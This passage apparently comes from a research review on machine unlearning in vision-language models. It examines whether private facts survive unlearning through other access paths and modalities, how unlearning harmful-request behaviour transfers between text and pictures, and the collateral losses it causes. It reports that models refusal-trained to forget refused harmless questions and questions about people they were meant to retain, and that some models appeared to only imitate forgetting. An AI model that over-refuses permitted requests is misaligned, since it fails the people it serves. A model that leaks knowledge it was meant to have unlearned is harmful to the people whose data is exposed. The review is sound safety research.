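The 8B model kept only about 7 per cent of its attribute access and 11 per cent each of its identity access and reconstruction. Sun and colleagues cite this model too as evidence that reconstruction survives direct forgetting, because its reconstruction score of 33.3 per cent is well above its direct-access score of 14.3. Before the model had learned any profiles, these scores were already 28.9 and 8.1. Reconstruction therefore ended only 4.4 percentage points above its starting level, a difference of two questions out of 45. The model had forgotten most of what these tests measure, except binding. It had also lost about a third of its attribute access for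 people it should have remembered.

The strength of the update may explain the contrast better than model size. When the researchers trained the 4B model to forget one person instead of five, reconstruction fell to 11.1 per cent and identity access to 9.1, but attribute access for retained people also fell, to 68.6 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not fit this pattern. When they changed only its vision weights, attribute access for five forgotten people fell from 98.6 to 25.7 per cent, still above the 13.3 per cent measured before learning, while the score for retained people stayed at 93.9.

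Comparing lookup directions provides stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Sun and colleagues took facts that the models had originally answered both ways, from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After unlearning, the 4B model gave the attribute in 40 per cent of cases but still named the person in all of them. The 8B model gave the attribute in 4 per cent and named the person in 60 per cent. An update could therefore stop a model from stating Marrow's occupation while it still named her when asked who surveys the harbour. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. It never named the person from the attribute, but 20 per cent of the facts remained accessible from the person's name or picture.

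Binding scores are harder to interpret because the correct answer is always yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to every binding question before it had learned any of the profiles, and the researchers leave the LLaVA models out of their conclusions about binding. They conclude that unlearning can make it easier for a model to link pictures of the same person, because MMUnlearner raised the smallest Qwen model's binding score for forgotten people from 42.5 to as much as 92.5 per cent. But the same update raised this 2-billion-weight model's score for retained people from 34.1 to 73.6 per cent, so the model may just have become more likely to say yes. In the 8B model, the score rose for forgotten people and fell for retained ones, which a general tendency to say yes would not explain, but the rise amounts to only five of 40 questions.

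Several other methods provide little evidence either way because they hardly changed even the direct answers, so the knowledge that remained was never hidden. NPO left the 4B model's attribute access at 97.1 per cent, and gradient ascent left it at 86.7 per cent.

### What internal measurements can show

A model's answers show only what it reveals under the ways of asking that someone has tried, so researchers also look at the vectors inside the model. *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined why forgetting from picture questions often fails to carry over to text. At each layer, it compared the vectors that a picture question and a text question about the same fact produced, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two questions produced distinct internal states, and unlearning with picture questions alone changed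 these states by unequal amounts.

The answers were consistent with this. On UMU-Bench's fill-in-the-blank questions about people the model was meant to forget, gradient difference trained on questions with pictures lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 88 to 36 per cent with a picture, but only from 74 to 70 per cent in text. Training on both kinds of question lowered text accuracy to 28 per cent, so training on text did affect the second path, but it also lowered text accuracy on people the model was meant to retain from 71 to 33 per cent.

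Li, Tan and colleagues then built a method that acts on both paths where they meet. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trained corrections to the vectors from which the model predicts its answer. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 14 per cent with a picture and 20 per cent in text, while accuracy on retained people fell only from 90 to 82 and from 71 to 63 per cent. These are good results for a pragmatist, but they also illustrate the sceptics' argument. The method leaves unchanged both the original weights and the vectors that the model computes from the picture and question before it begins to answer, so any information about the person in those vectors is still there.

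Unlearning usually changes the weights themselves, which makes similarity between vectors much weaker evidence. Suppose an internal vector has a component of length 10 for the pose, the lighting and the type of question, and a component of length 1, at right angles to it, for Marrow's identity. Removing the identity component completely leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995. High similarity between the vectors before and after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the model kept the knowledge. Nor does low similarity prove removal, because an update can move a fact into a different direction where later layers can still use it or another researcher's measurement can still detect it.

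Comparison with a retrained model gives only limited evidence about whether the knowledge remains. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compares 234 unlearned models from the LLaVA family, each with a reference model trained only on the retained data. Of the 170 that still performed well on that data, 78 per cent had moved closer to the reference in their accuracy scores, but 94 per cent had moved farther from it in their internal vectors. This fits the view that the models learned to imitate forgetting, but the same result could occur if the updates had removed the facts and disturbed something else. For example, if the original vector is at $(0, 0)$ and the reference is at $(1, 0)$, an update that moves the vector to $(0, 2)$ increases the distance from 1 to about 2.2, whether or not the fact survives. The paper itself cautions that this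 distance does not show whether information is gone.

The two kinds of score also disagree in experiments on image classifiers. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), the method whose accuracy was closest to that of a retrained model differed most from that model in its internal features for forgotten images. But *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes from similar measurements that a model can unlearn successfully without reproducing the retrained model's internal vectors.

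A more direct approach is to try to read the fact out of the vectors. If a simple classifier can find Marrow's occupation in the unlearned model's vectors but not in those of a model that never learned it, the information is still there. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there, because another classifier might find it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore turned to two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect the knowledge in the weights directly, which nobody can yet do for a whole vision-language model.

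### What a model could infer anyway

Defenders of unlearning reply that a correct answer does not always show that the model kept what it was meant to forget. If Tobias Marrow's profile stays in the training data and mentions that his sister surveys the harbour, a model that never saw Ilse's profile could also answer the question about the glassblower's sister. The developer meant to keep that fact. A test of hidden knowledge must therefore compare the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained data.

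In IDUnlearn-Bench's runs with MMUnlearner, at least one of the paths recovered a forgotten person's medication 98.7 per cent of the time on average. But 41 of the 60 people have "None" as their medication, so a model can get this right by giving the most common answer. Recovery was lower for unique facts, at 30.7 per cent for ID numbers and 32.0 per cent for addresses, but these figures are better evidence that knowledge remained because unique facts are much harder to guess.

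The comparison in the table above is also imperfect because the model "before learning the profiles" had not seen the 55 retained people either. A model trained on those 55 would know the usual answers and some of the relationships, and might do better than 24.4 per cent on reconstruction. Sun and colleagues trained such a model as the reference for NPO, but their results tables do not include it. Part of the gap between 24.4 and 75.6 per cent in the 4B model may therefore come from legitimate knowledge of the retained people.

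Khan and colleagues did make the comparison, in a further experiment with LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. When they reordered the answer options, the unlearned models answered 25 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 6 per cent for the model trained only on retained data. Inference from the retained data cannot easily explain that difference. However, a single reference model is an imperfect standard, because another training run on the same data might behave differently.

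A test can also supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations of text models introduce substantial new information, which may re-teach the model during the test. A question about Marrow that lists her town, her brother and the tools of her trade already contains most of the knowledge being tested.

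When a model learned about real people in its original training, developers usually can't afford to build the comparison model, but they can still say exactly what they have tried. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a study of text models questioned in several languages, recommends that every claim of forgetting state which access paths the researchers tested.

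## Does forgetting carry over to new images, wordings and modalities?

An unlearning update uses a limited set of pictures and questions, but a user can upload a new photograph, reword the question or ask it without a picture. Optimists expect a good update to work in all these cases, while sceptics expect the old answers to return once a question differs enough from the training examples. Pragmatists need suppression to hold only for likely requests, but nearly all of those will involve new pictures or wordings.

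### New pictures of the same thing

Chew and colleagues built GEMMU partly because many benchmarks test forgetting on the same examples that the update used. Of the eight earlier benchmarks they compared, five did this, including CLEAR, FIUBench and UMU-Bench, and the other three only partly separated the test examples from those used in the update. Good scores on the five may therefore not hold for new pictures.

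GEMMU splits 139 concepts into a forget set and a retain set. Each concept has five pictures for training and ten different ones for testing. The questions ask for related knowledge, such as the country where Berlin Cathedral stands. Each question has two versions, one with a picture and one that names the concept in text, and the test questions reword the training questions. The researchers applied nine unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, tuning each method separately.

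Chew and colleagues found that testing on the training examples overstates both forgetting and retention. Accuracy on the forget set was lower for the training pictures than for new ones, while accuracy on the retain set was higher. The gap was much larger for picture questions than for text questions. The evidence comes from training curves for example runs, so the average gap across the nine methods is unclear.

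A simplified model of a single layer suggests why pictures widen the gap. Suppose the layer's input for each photograph of Ilse Marrow is the sum of a part $s$, which all photographs of her share, and a part $n_i$, which depends on pose, lighting and background. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another and that every $n_i$ has the same length. An update based on $m$ photographs points along their average, and its effect on any photograph is proportional to

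$$\lVert s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{m}\ \text{ for a training photograph,}\qquad \lVert s\rVert^2\ \text{ for a new one.}$$

If $n$ is twice as long as $s$, an update on five photographs affects each of them 1.8 times as much as it affects a new one. With 50 photographs, the ratio falls to 1.08. Text questions about Marrow probably vary less than photographs, because they all contain her name. If $n$ is only half as long as $s$, an update on five wordings gives a ratio of 1.05.

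### Losing the link or losing the concept

Comparing picture and text questions also helps show what an update has changed. If a model fails only on picture questions, the update has broken the link between the picture and the knowledge. If it fails on both, the update may have removed the concept itself. Chew and colleagues classified the nine methods this way. The table shows how far scores on the held-out forget questions fell, as a percentage of their original level.

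| Method | LLaVA, picture | LLaVA, text | Qwen, picture | Qwen, text | What the method mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 95.3 | 12.8 | 96.2 | 1.9 | Link |
| SCRUB | 77.3 | 15.2 | 97.5 | 58.5 | Link |
| Refusal training | 50.6 | 32.6 | 64.6 | 38.0 | Link |
| Gradient difference | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 86.1 | Concept |
| Gradient ascent | 34.4 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | Concept |
| NPO | 16.4 | 34.2 | 56.1 | 46.2 | Concept |
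| MANU (pruning) | 39.6 | 24.9 | 50.5 | 56.8 | Concept |
| LLMU (unrelated answers) | 32.0 | 38.3 | 34.1 | 32.1 | Concept |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 45.0 | 71.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | Inconsistent |

RMU, which pushes a layer's internal vectors towards a random one, is the clearest case of a broken link between pictures and knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent when they included pictures, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent when they were text only. The text knowledge survived even though the forget set also included text questions.

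Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so a score of 2.5 per cent suggests that RMU disrupted the model's ability to answer these picture questions at all. The disruption was well targeted, since accuracy on pictures of retained concepts fell only from 86.7 to 84.3 per cent.

The "concept" label means only that scores fell by broadly similar amounts with and without pictures. NPO has this label, but on LLaVA it lowered scores by only a sixth on picture questions and a third on text questions. Gradient difference came closest to making the models fail on both kinds of question, but it also did the most harm to retained concepts.

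Other benchmarks give conflicting results on whether forgetting is weaker for picture questions or text questions. *PULSE* (2025) found that accuracy fell from 78.0 to 9.6 per cent with pictures but only from 76.8 to 35.2 per cent in text. Accuracy also fell less in text than with pictures when the update changed only the language model. But *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), a benchmark for copyrighted characters and logos, found that gradient ascent, with or without a KL penalty, suppressed text answers well but picture answers much less.

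### From text to pictures and back

To find out how forgetting spreads between modalities, researchers need to train a model in one (text alone, or text with a picture) and test it in the other. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the UNLINK-VL benchmark, which has 250 real entities to forget, including people, landmarks, organisations and films, and 500 related ones to retain. The benchmark includes only entities that models from two families, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, recognised from both the name and a picture.

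The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. For text unlearning, the model trains on short passages that name the entity. For picture unlearning, the same passages replace the name with a phrase such as "the person in the picture" and come with a photograph. The tests use a different photograph. Each test question has a text version and a picture version with the same answer, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable.

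The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, in per cent, on direct questions about the forgotten entities when unlearning could change all the model's weights. Here DPO trains the model to prefer false statements about these entities to true ones.

| Method | Text unlearning, text test | Text unlearning, picture test | Picture unlearning, picture test | Picture unlearning, text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
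| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

Let $F_{ab}$ be the fall in accuracy, as a share of its original level, after unlearning in modality $a$ and testing in modality $b$, with $T$ for text and $P$ for pictures. For NPO after picture unlearning,

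$$F_{PP} = \frac{82.6-45.2}{82.6} = 45.3\%, \qquad F_{PT} = \frac{85.1-62.9}{85.1} = 26.1\%$$

so moving from picture tests to text tests loses 19.2 percentage points of forgetting. In the other direction, from text unlearning to picture tests, the loss is about 27 points. Across the four methods, each with full updates and with LoRA, the average loss was 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 points from pictures to text. About 29 per cent of the effect of text unlearning therefore carried over to pictures, compared with about 61 per cent of the effect of picture unlearning on text.

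Even the 29 per cent figure probably overstates how much targeted forgetting carried over to picture questions. After text unlearning, accuracy on picture questions fell by an average of 7.1 points for forgotten entities and 8.1 points for retained ones, so the update seems to have weakened the model's answers about pictures in general. After picture unlearning, accuracy on text questions fell by 16.3 points for forgotten entities and 8.7 for retained ones, so some of that forgetting was selective.

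In Qwen3-VL-32B, which the researchers updated only with LoRA, the loss was again larger from text to pictures (14.0 to 16.2 points) than from pictures to text (6.3 to 10.3 points).

If a developer unlearns facts about real entities only in text, most of the answers will probably remain available through a photograph. Sceptics predict roughly this result. Picture unlearning is harder for them to explain, because it partly succeeded and also changed the answers to text questions that were not used in the update.

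### Rewordings and two-step questions

UNLINK-VL also includes a reworded version of every direct question, and 3,398 questions that require two steps. A two-step question might ask which region Ilse Marrow works in. The model must recall that she works in Port Calder and then where Port Calder is. Only the first fact is about her, so a model that has lost it should only be able to guess.

When training and testing used the same modality, unlearning reduced accuracy by an average of about 31 per cent of its original level on direct questions, 24 per cent on reworded questions and 16 per cent on two-step questions. It therefore kept most of its effect when the wording changed, but only about half when the model had to combine two facts. Even after NPO with full updates, which suppressed the most, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 50.7 per cent of two-step questions with pictures correctly, compared with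 66.9 per cent before unlearning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that forgotten knowledge remains recoverable. But some correct answers may be guesses, since a two-step question can have an easily guessed answer, such as a large country. Measuring how many are guesses would require a comparison model trained without these entities, which is impractical here.

A wrong answer to a two-step question does not prove forgetting either, because a model that has learned two facts can still fail to combine them. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to name invented people from written descriptions and to give each person's favourite number from the name. The model was almost perfect at each task, but when asked for the number from a description, it was right only 11 per cent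 of the time. When it had learned the names from pictures instead, it gave the right number from a picture 65 per cent of the time.

### Harmful requests

Research on harmful requests suggests the opposite. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned that because every input to a vision-language model passes through its language model, text-only unlearning there might also protect against harmful requests that include images. Their loss combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, refusal training and a KL penalty on ordinary questions.

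An AI classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a program counted replies that contained no standard refusal phrase. By Llama Guard's labels, text unlearning lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one collection of requests with pictures and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another. Text unlearning took 2.2 hours, compared with 14.7 hours for unlearning with pictures.

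Picture unlearning was less effective. On text requests, it lowered the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 48.4 to 31.6 per cent, while text unlearning lowered it to 3.6. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of harmful content in their picture data. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since ordinary fine-tuning towards refusals left 43.3 per cent of text requests without a refusal with the same narrow pictures, but 24.4 per cent with a more varied collection.

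*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with the same kind of loss on three models that feed pictures into the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 uses a projector, InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS adds attention layers throughout its language model that take input from the picture. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful when each model was tested in the modality the update had not used.

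| Model | Text unlearning, picture requests (%), before → after | Picture unlearning, text requests (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 |

For LLaVA, the difference was even larger on the other measure, the share of responses without a refusal phrase. That share was 0.9 per cent for picture requests after text unlearning, and 40.3 per cent for text requests after picture unlearning. But the protection from text unlearning weakened when the researchers altered the visual inputs.

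Balaji and colleagues then designed CrossInf to improve transfer. It estimates how strongly changes to each block of weights would affect replies in the other modality, and applies the unlearning loss only to the most influential blocks. The estimate requires a small set of examples in the other modality, but the method does not train on them. After picture unlearning, CrossInf lowered LLaVA's rate of harmful replies to text requests from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3 to 43.1 per cent. They explain that many of these replies were repetitive and useless but contained no standard refusal.

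The low rates from Llama Guard are probably too optimistic. Three people checked a sample of replies and found that the classifier had missed 74 per cent of the unsafe ones written after unlearning. Even so, on both measures, forgetting in LLaVA transfers better from text to pictures than from pictures to text.

### Possible reasons for the opposite results

The two lines of research disagree mainly about how much text unlearning carries over to pictures. The share of forgetting that carries over is $F_{TP}/F_{TT}$ from text to pictures and $F_{PT}/F_{PP}$ from pictures to text. For facts in UNLINK-VL, these shares average 0.29 and 0.61. For harmful requests to LLaVA, they are 0.99 and 0.65 when Llama Guard judges the responses, and 1.02 and 0.45 when refusal phrases are counted. Text unlearning therefore carries over almost completely for harmful requests but much less for facts, while picture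 unlearning carries over only partly in both cases. No study has established why, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

**Behaviour versus facts.** One general signal may control whether a model refuses a request, while each fact about a person needs its own path from a name or a face. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) gives evidence of a shared signal. The researchers took a model's average internal vector for text requests that it refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. Strengthening this direction also made models refuse harmful pictures more often, although the researchers had used no pictures to find it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in ten models depended mainly on the text of a request and much less on the image.

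A picture question about Ilse Marrow, by contrast, does not contain her name. If text unlearning suppresses facts only when the name appears, it will not affect that question. In layer tests by Ko and colleagues, names had their main effect in earlier layers of LLaVA than faces did, which suggests how this could happen. Changes to how early layers process a name would not affect a face, but text questions also pass through the later layers, so changes made there for faces could affect both. This would explain why forgetting of facts transfers better from pictures to text than the reverse.

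Vision-language models are also generally worse at recalling facts about an entity from its picture than from its name, even without unlearning. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing an entity's name with its image halved recall. This gap cannot explain much of UNLINK-VL's result, because the entities in UNLINK-VL were chosen to be recognisable and the model had similar accuracy in both modalities before unlearning.

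**Model architecture.** The studies of harmful requests used older models than UNLINK-VL, and none of them tested facts. An earlier result suggests that the model affects how much forgetting carries over. In the *CAUSE* experiments on LLaVA-1.5, only about 9 per cent of the forgetting from picture unlearning with gradient difference carried over to text, compared with an average of 61 per cent in UNLINK-VL's experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B. But the facts in *CAUSE* were injected, unlike those in UNLINK-VL, so the difference may not be due to the model.

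Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between their three models to how each combines pictures with text. But when they ran the same picture-unlearning setting twice on IDEFICS, the share of text requests without a refusal was 31.9 per cent in one run and 4.2 per cent in the other. Differences between single runs of different models may therefore be due to chance.

The choice of training loss affects how much a model forgets, but it is unlikely to explain the reversal alone. All four losses in UNLINK-VL transferred better from pictures to text. With full updates, the shares for refusal training were 0.32 from text to pictures and 0.60 from pictures to text, close to the overall averages. The studies of harmful requests combined gradient ascent with refusal training, whereas UNLINK-VL tested them separately, so the combination may behave differently.

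A question about a birthplace has one right answer, and a model counts as remembering only if it gives that answer. A harmful request has many possible harmful replies, and both a refusal and meaningless text can count as success with Llama Guard. Training that makes a model broadly more likely to refuse or produce nonsense could therefore look like excellent transfer. Balaji and colleagues also tested text unlearning on 500 picture requests but picture unlearning on only 72 text requests, with different training data for each. If the text requests were harder to refuse, they would make picture unlearning look less effective than it was.

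**How the model learned the material.** Wen and colleagues taught models to name invented people from either pictures or descriptions, then used either modality to unlearn the names by training the models on wrong ones. When unlearning used the same modality as learning, accuracy fell by similar proportions in both modalities. When it used the other modality, accuracy fell mostly in the modality used for unlearning. UNLINK-VL found that text unlearning carried over poorly to pictures of famous people, whereas Wen and colleagues' results predict that it should carry over well if models learn most facts about these people from text. Either these facts depend on pictures more than expected, or the pattern for invented names does not extend to facts from the original training.

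The first explanation fits the results best because it accounts for the direction in which the studies disagree. But the studies of facts and those of harmful requests also used different models, data and measures, so the existing results cannot confirm it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would unlearn facts and harmful answers separately in the same models. It could use LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and a model with extra attention layers like those in IDEFICS. Researchers would unlearn each kind of material in either text or pictures, with either gradient difference or refusal training. Running each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 updates in all, would show how much results vary by chance.

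Every target would need matched text and picture versions, as in UNLINK-VL, with equal numbers and variety of training examples. The tests would use new pictures and new wordings, as in GEMMU. For each combination of model, target and loss, researchers would then calculate

$$A = \frac{F_{TP}}{F_{TT}} - \frac{F_{PT}}{F_{PP}}$$

A positive $A$ means that forgetting carries over better from text to pictures. $A$ averages −0.32 for the facts in UNLINK-VL and is +0.34 for harmful requests to LLaVA, as judged by Llama Guard. If the kind of target explains the difference, $A$ should be positive for harmful answers and negative for facts in every model. If architecture or the loss explains it, the sign should change with the model or the loss. To test the measure, researchers could score the same replies in several ways and have people check a sample. If the sign changed with the scoring method,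 measurement would explain at least part of the difference.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding any image, even a blank one, changes how readily models refuse. The experiment should therefore repeat the text tests with a blank image to separate this shift from the effect of what the pictures show.

Tests of facts should also ask the model to identify the person or thing in each picture before answering. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used this check to separate failures of recognition from failures of recall, and discarded pictures that a model could not identify. After unlearning, researchers would instead keep those cases and count them separately. If the model still named Ilse Marrow but could not give her occupation, the update would have affected recall of that fact, whereas a failure to recognise her would point to the link between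 her face and her identity.

Researchers could also teach a model invented facts through text alone or pictures alone, then make it unlearn them, to test whether the original modality controls transfer. If it does, $A$ should change with the modality even when the model, loss and measure stay the same.

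## What vision-language models lose

An update meant only to stop a model from answering questions about Ilse Marrow can also affect how it answers questions about other people, describes Marrow's photograph, responds to harmless questions, reasons in several steps and writes sentences. These abilities are listed from most to least related to the target. Standard tests of general ability detect many losses in the less related abilities but can miss losses in the closely related ones.

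### Other people and similar objects

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* compares 13 unlearning methods on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers collected 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities whom the model could usually name. They tried to make it forget three of the celebrities and remember the other seven.

In the table, forgetting is the share of answers about the three that don't name them. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows Alex Ferguson, an answer counts as forgetting if it doesn't confirm who the person is. Retention is the share of correct answers about the seven. General ability is the average score on four standard tests of skills such as reading text in pictures and solving college-level problems. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the target's scores lowered, and SLUG changes a single layer.

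| Method | Forgetting, naming (%) | Retention, naming (%) | Forgetting, yes or no (%) | Retention, yes or no (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7 | 81.1 | 2.0 | 99.1 | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient difference | 100.0 | 1.6 | 75.0 | 6.3 | 52.6 |
| NPO | 99.7 | 4.7 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 54.6 |
| UNDIAL | 99.7 | 2.7 | 36.0 | 83.4 | 58.2 |
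| SLUG | 95.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.0 | 86.9 | 59.0 | 99.3 | 60.7 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 60.5 |

Gradient ascent made the model forget the three celebrities completely, but it could no longer name the other seven either. Gradient difference and NPO were almost as destructive. After UNDIAL, the model named hardly any of the seven but still confirmed who they were in 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions. UNDIAL seems to have suppressed their names more than it damaged recognition, although a tendency to say yes would also raise this score.

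Forgetting also looks weaker on the yes-or-no questions. MMUnlearner stopped the model from naming the three celebrities, but the model still confirmed their identities 41 per cent of the time. HFRU reduced this to 4 per cent and had the best results overall. However, the same five researchers developed HFRU and ran the comparison. HFRU also rewards the model for naming the seven people on whom they measured retention.

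Distant damage can vary between experiments with the same method. Jia and colleagues' HFRU paper also applied gradient ascent to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using photographs from the same collection. General ability stayed at 59.9, whereas it fell to 46.6 in the other experiment. Retention on direct naming questions still fell to zero, so the nearby loss appeared in both experiments.

Jia and colleagues found a similar loss for objects using PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. After gradient ascent, the model correctly named 8.1 per cent of the objects it was meant to keep, down from 95.7 per cent. Rewording the questions raised this to 73.9 per cent, but also reduced forgetting from 100 per cent to 17.5 per cent. Much of the forgetting and the damage therefore depended on how the questions were phrased.

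### Related facts and the size of the update

UNLINK-VL also measures how much a model still knows about the related entities it is meant to remember. Liu and colleagues compared updating all of Qwen3-VL-8B's weights with updating it through LoRA. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on picture questions after picture unlearning. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 82.6 per cent on the targets and 80.8 per cent on the related entities.

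| Method | Full update, targets | Full update, related entities | LoRA, targets | LoRA, related entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.2 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 26.6 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| NPO | 37.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 7.1 |
| Refusal training | 33.8 | 10.9 | 22.1 | 4.6 |

Across all combinations of training and test modality, full updates lowered accuracy on the targets by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did. They also lowered retention by 5.3 to 9.1 points more. Liu and colleagues recommend full updates when suppression matters most and LoRA when preserving other knowledge matters more.

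LoRA also produced more forgetting per point of retention lost. With NPO, the ratio was 3.4 to 1 for LoRA and 2.5 to 1 for the full update. This doesn't prove that LoRA is inherently more selective, because the first few points of forgetting may reduce retention the least. A full update that stopped earlier might do equally well.

### Why averages hide losses

Liu and colleagues also ran the LoRA-updated models on ten general tests, and most scores barely changed. Every score on the broad MME test stayed within 0.6 per cent of the original. Scores for reading text in pictures changed by at most 0.7 points, and scores for detecting absent objects changed by about half a point.

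ScienceQA was an exception. Gradient ascent lowered the score from 74.3 to 68.5, whether the unlearning data was text or pictures. NPO lowered it to 70.1 with text and 71.4 with pictures. Gradient ascent with text also lowered the score on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures, from 78.9 to 76.2. These results cover only LoRA, the gentler kind of update, so they don't show that full updates would preserve general ability as well.

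An average can make such losses look small. If a skill accounts for a share $w_k$ of an average score and the model's score on it changes by $d_k$ points, the average changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Nine of the ten tests use a 100-point scale, and their average fell only from 76.8 to 75.8 after text unlearning with gradient ascent. The ScienceQA score fell by almost six points, but a 4.3-point rise on MathVision, a mathematics test, offset most of that loss in the average. Liu and colleagues attribute such small gains to retained ability or variation in the tests, so the rise may not reflect real improvement.

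A model can lose a skill that the tests leave out without any change in its average score. If 1 per cent of test questions asked for a person's name, a fall in naming accuracy from 81 per cent to zero would lower the average by 0.8 points. This helps explain how Qwen2.5-VL-3B could lose nearly all its ability to name the seven retained celebrities after unlearning with UNDIAL, while its general score fell by less than two points.

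Averaging forgetting and retention scores together can also give very different models nearly the same result. In the celebrity comparison, the average of the six scores was 50.5 for the original model, which still recognised almost everyone, including the people to be forgotten, and 50.0 for the model updated by gradient ascent, which could not recognise anyone.

### Descriptions and replacement answers

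A model that doesn't know who is in a photograph can still describe the person. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) confirmed this in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* by asking a LLaVA-1.6 model for specific information about people in celebrity photographs. When the model recognised the person, its answers averaged 4.0 proper nouns and 0.7 colour words. When it didn't, they averaged 0.05 proper nouns and 2.7 colour words, because it described clothes, hair and background instead.

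Kim and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should behave the same way. They made two versions of LLaVA-1.6 forget ten celebrities, using the same retain-set training with every method. All the methods stopped the models from disclosing personal details, but most left them unable to give a useful answer. In the paper's example, the original model recognised the singer Rihanna. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "known", and after NPO it returned an empty answer. Training on randomly chosen unrelated answers made it identify her as Donald Trump, and refusal training made it reply that it was not the best source for that information.

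Another AI model rated how informative the answers were and how much invented content they contained. The scores in the results range from 1 to 5. The table shows results for the version of LLaVA-1.6 built on the Mistral language model.

| Method | Informative, forgotten people | Invented content, forgotten people | Informative, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
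| Gradient ascent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| NPO | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Random answers | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Refusal training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PUBG | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues propose PUBG, a method that trains the model to give visual descriptions in place of the forgotten facts. They obtain these descriptions by instructing the original model to forget the person and focus on what is visible. They then combine training on the descriptions with gradient ascent on the private answers. After PUBG, the model described Rihanna's hair, complexion and make-up.

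Their forgetting test cannot distinguish such a description from an empty reply. An answer passes if it overlaps with another person's Wikipedia summary at least as much as with the target's, so an empty answer, which overlaps with neither, also passes. Gradient ascent and refusal training also received the best possible score for avoiding invented content because their answers had almost no content.

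After refusal training, the model also often refused to answer questions about people whose information it was meant to retain. Similarly, the refusal-trained model in SafeEraser refused harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones.

A model can also invent answers while its general ability stays normal. Jia and colleagues tested SimNPO, the simplified version of NPO proposed in *Simplicity Prevails*, on their celebrity photographs. An AI evaluator judged all the resulting model's answers completely irrelevant to the pictures, yet the model scored 59.7 for general ability, compared with 59.9 for the original model.

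Short factual questions can produce similar mistakes. In UNLINK-VL, the LoRA versions of Qwen3-VL-8B answered "South America", "Canada" or "Lancaster" when asked for Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading, Pennsylvania. Even refusal training led to some of these wrong answers. A test that checks only for "West Reading" would count all these answers as successful forgetting.

### Leaks and damage in written reasoning

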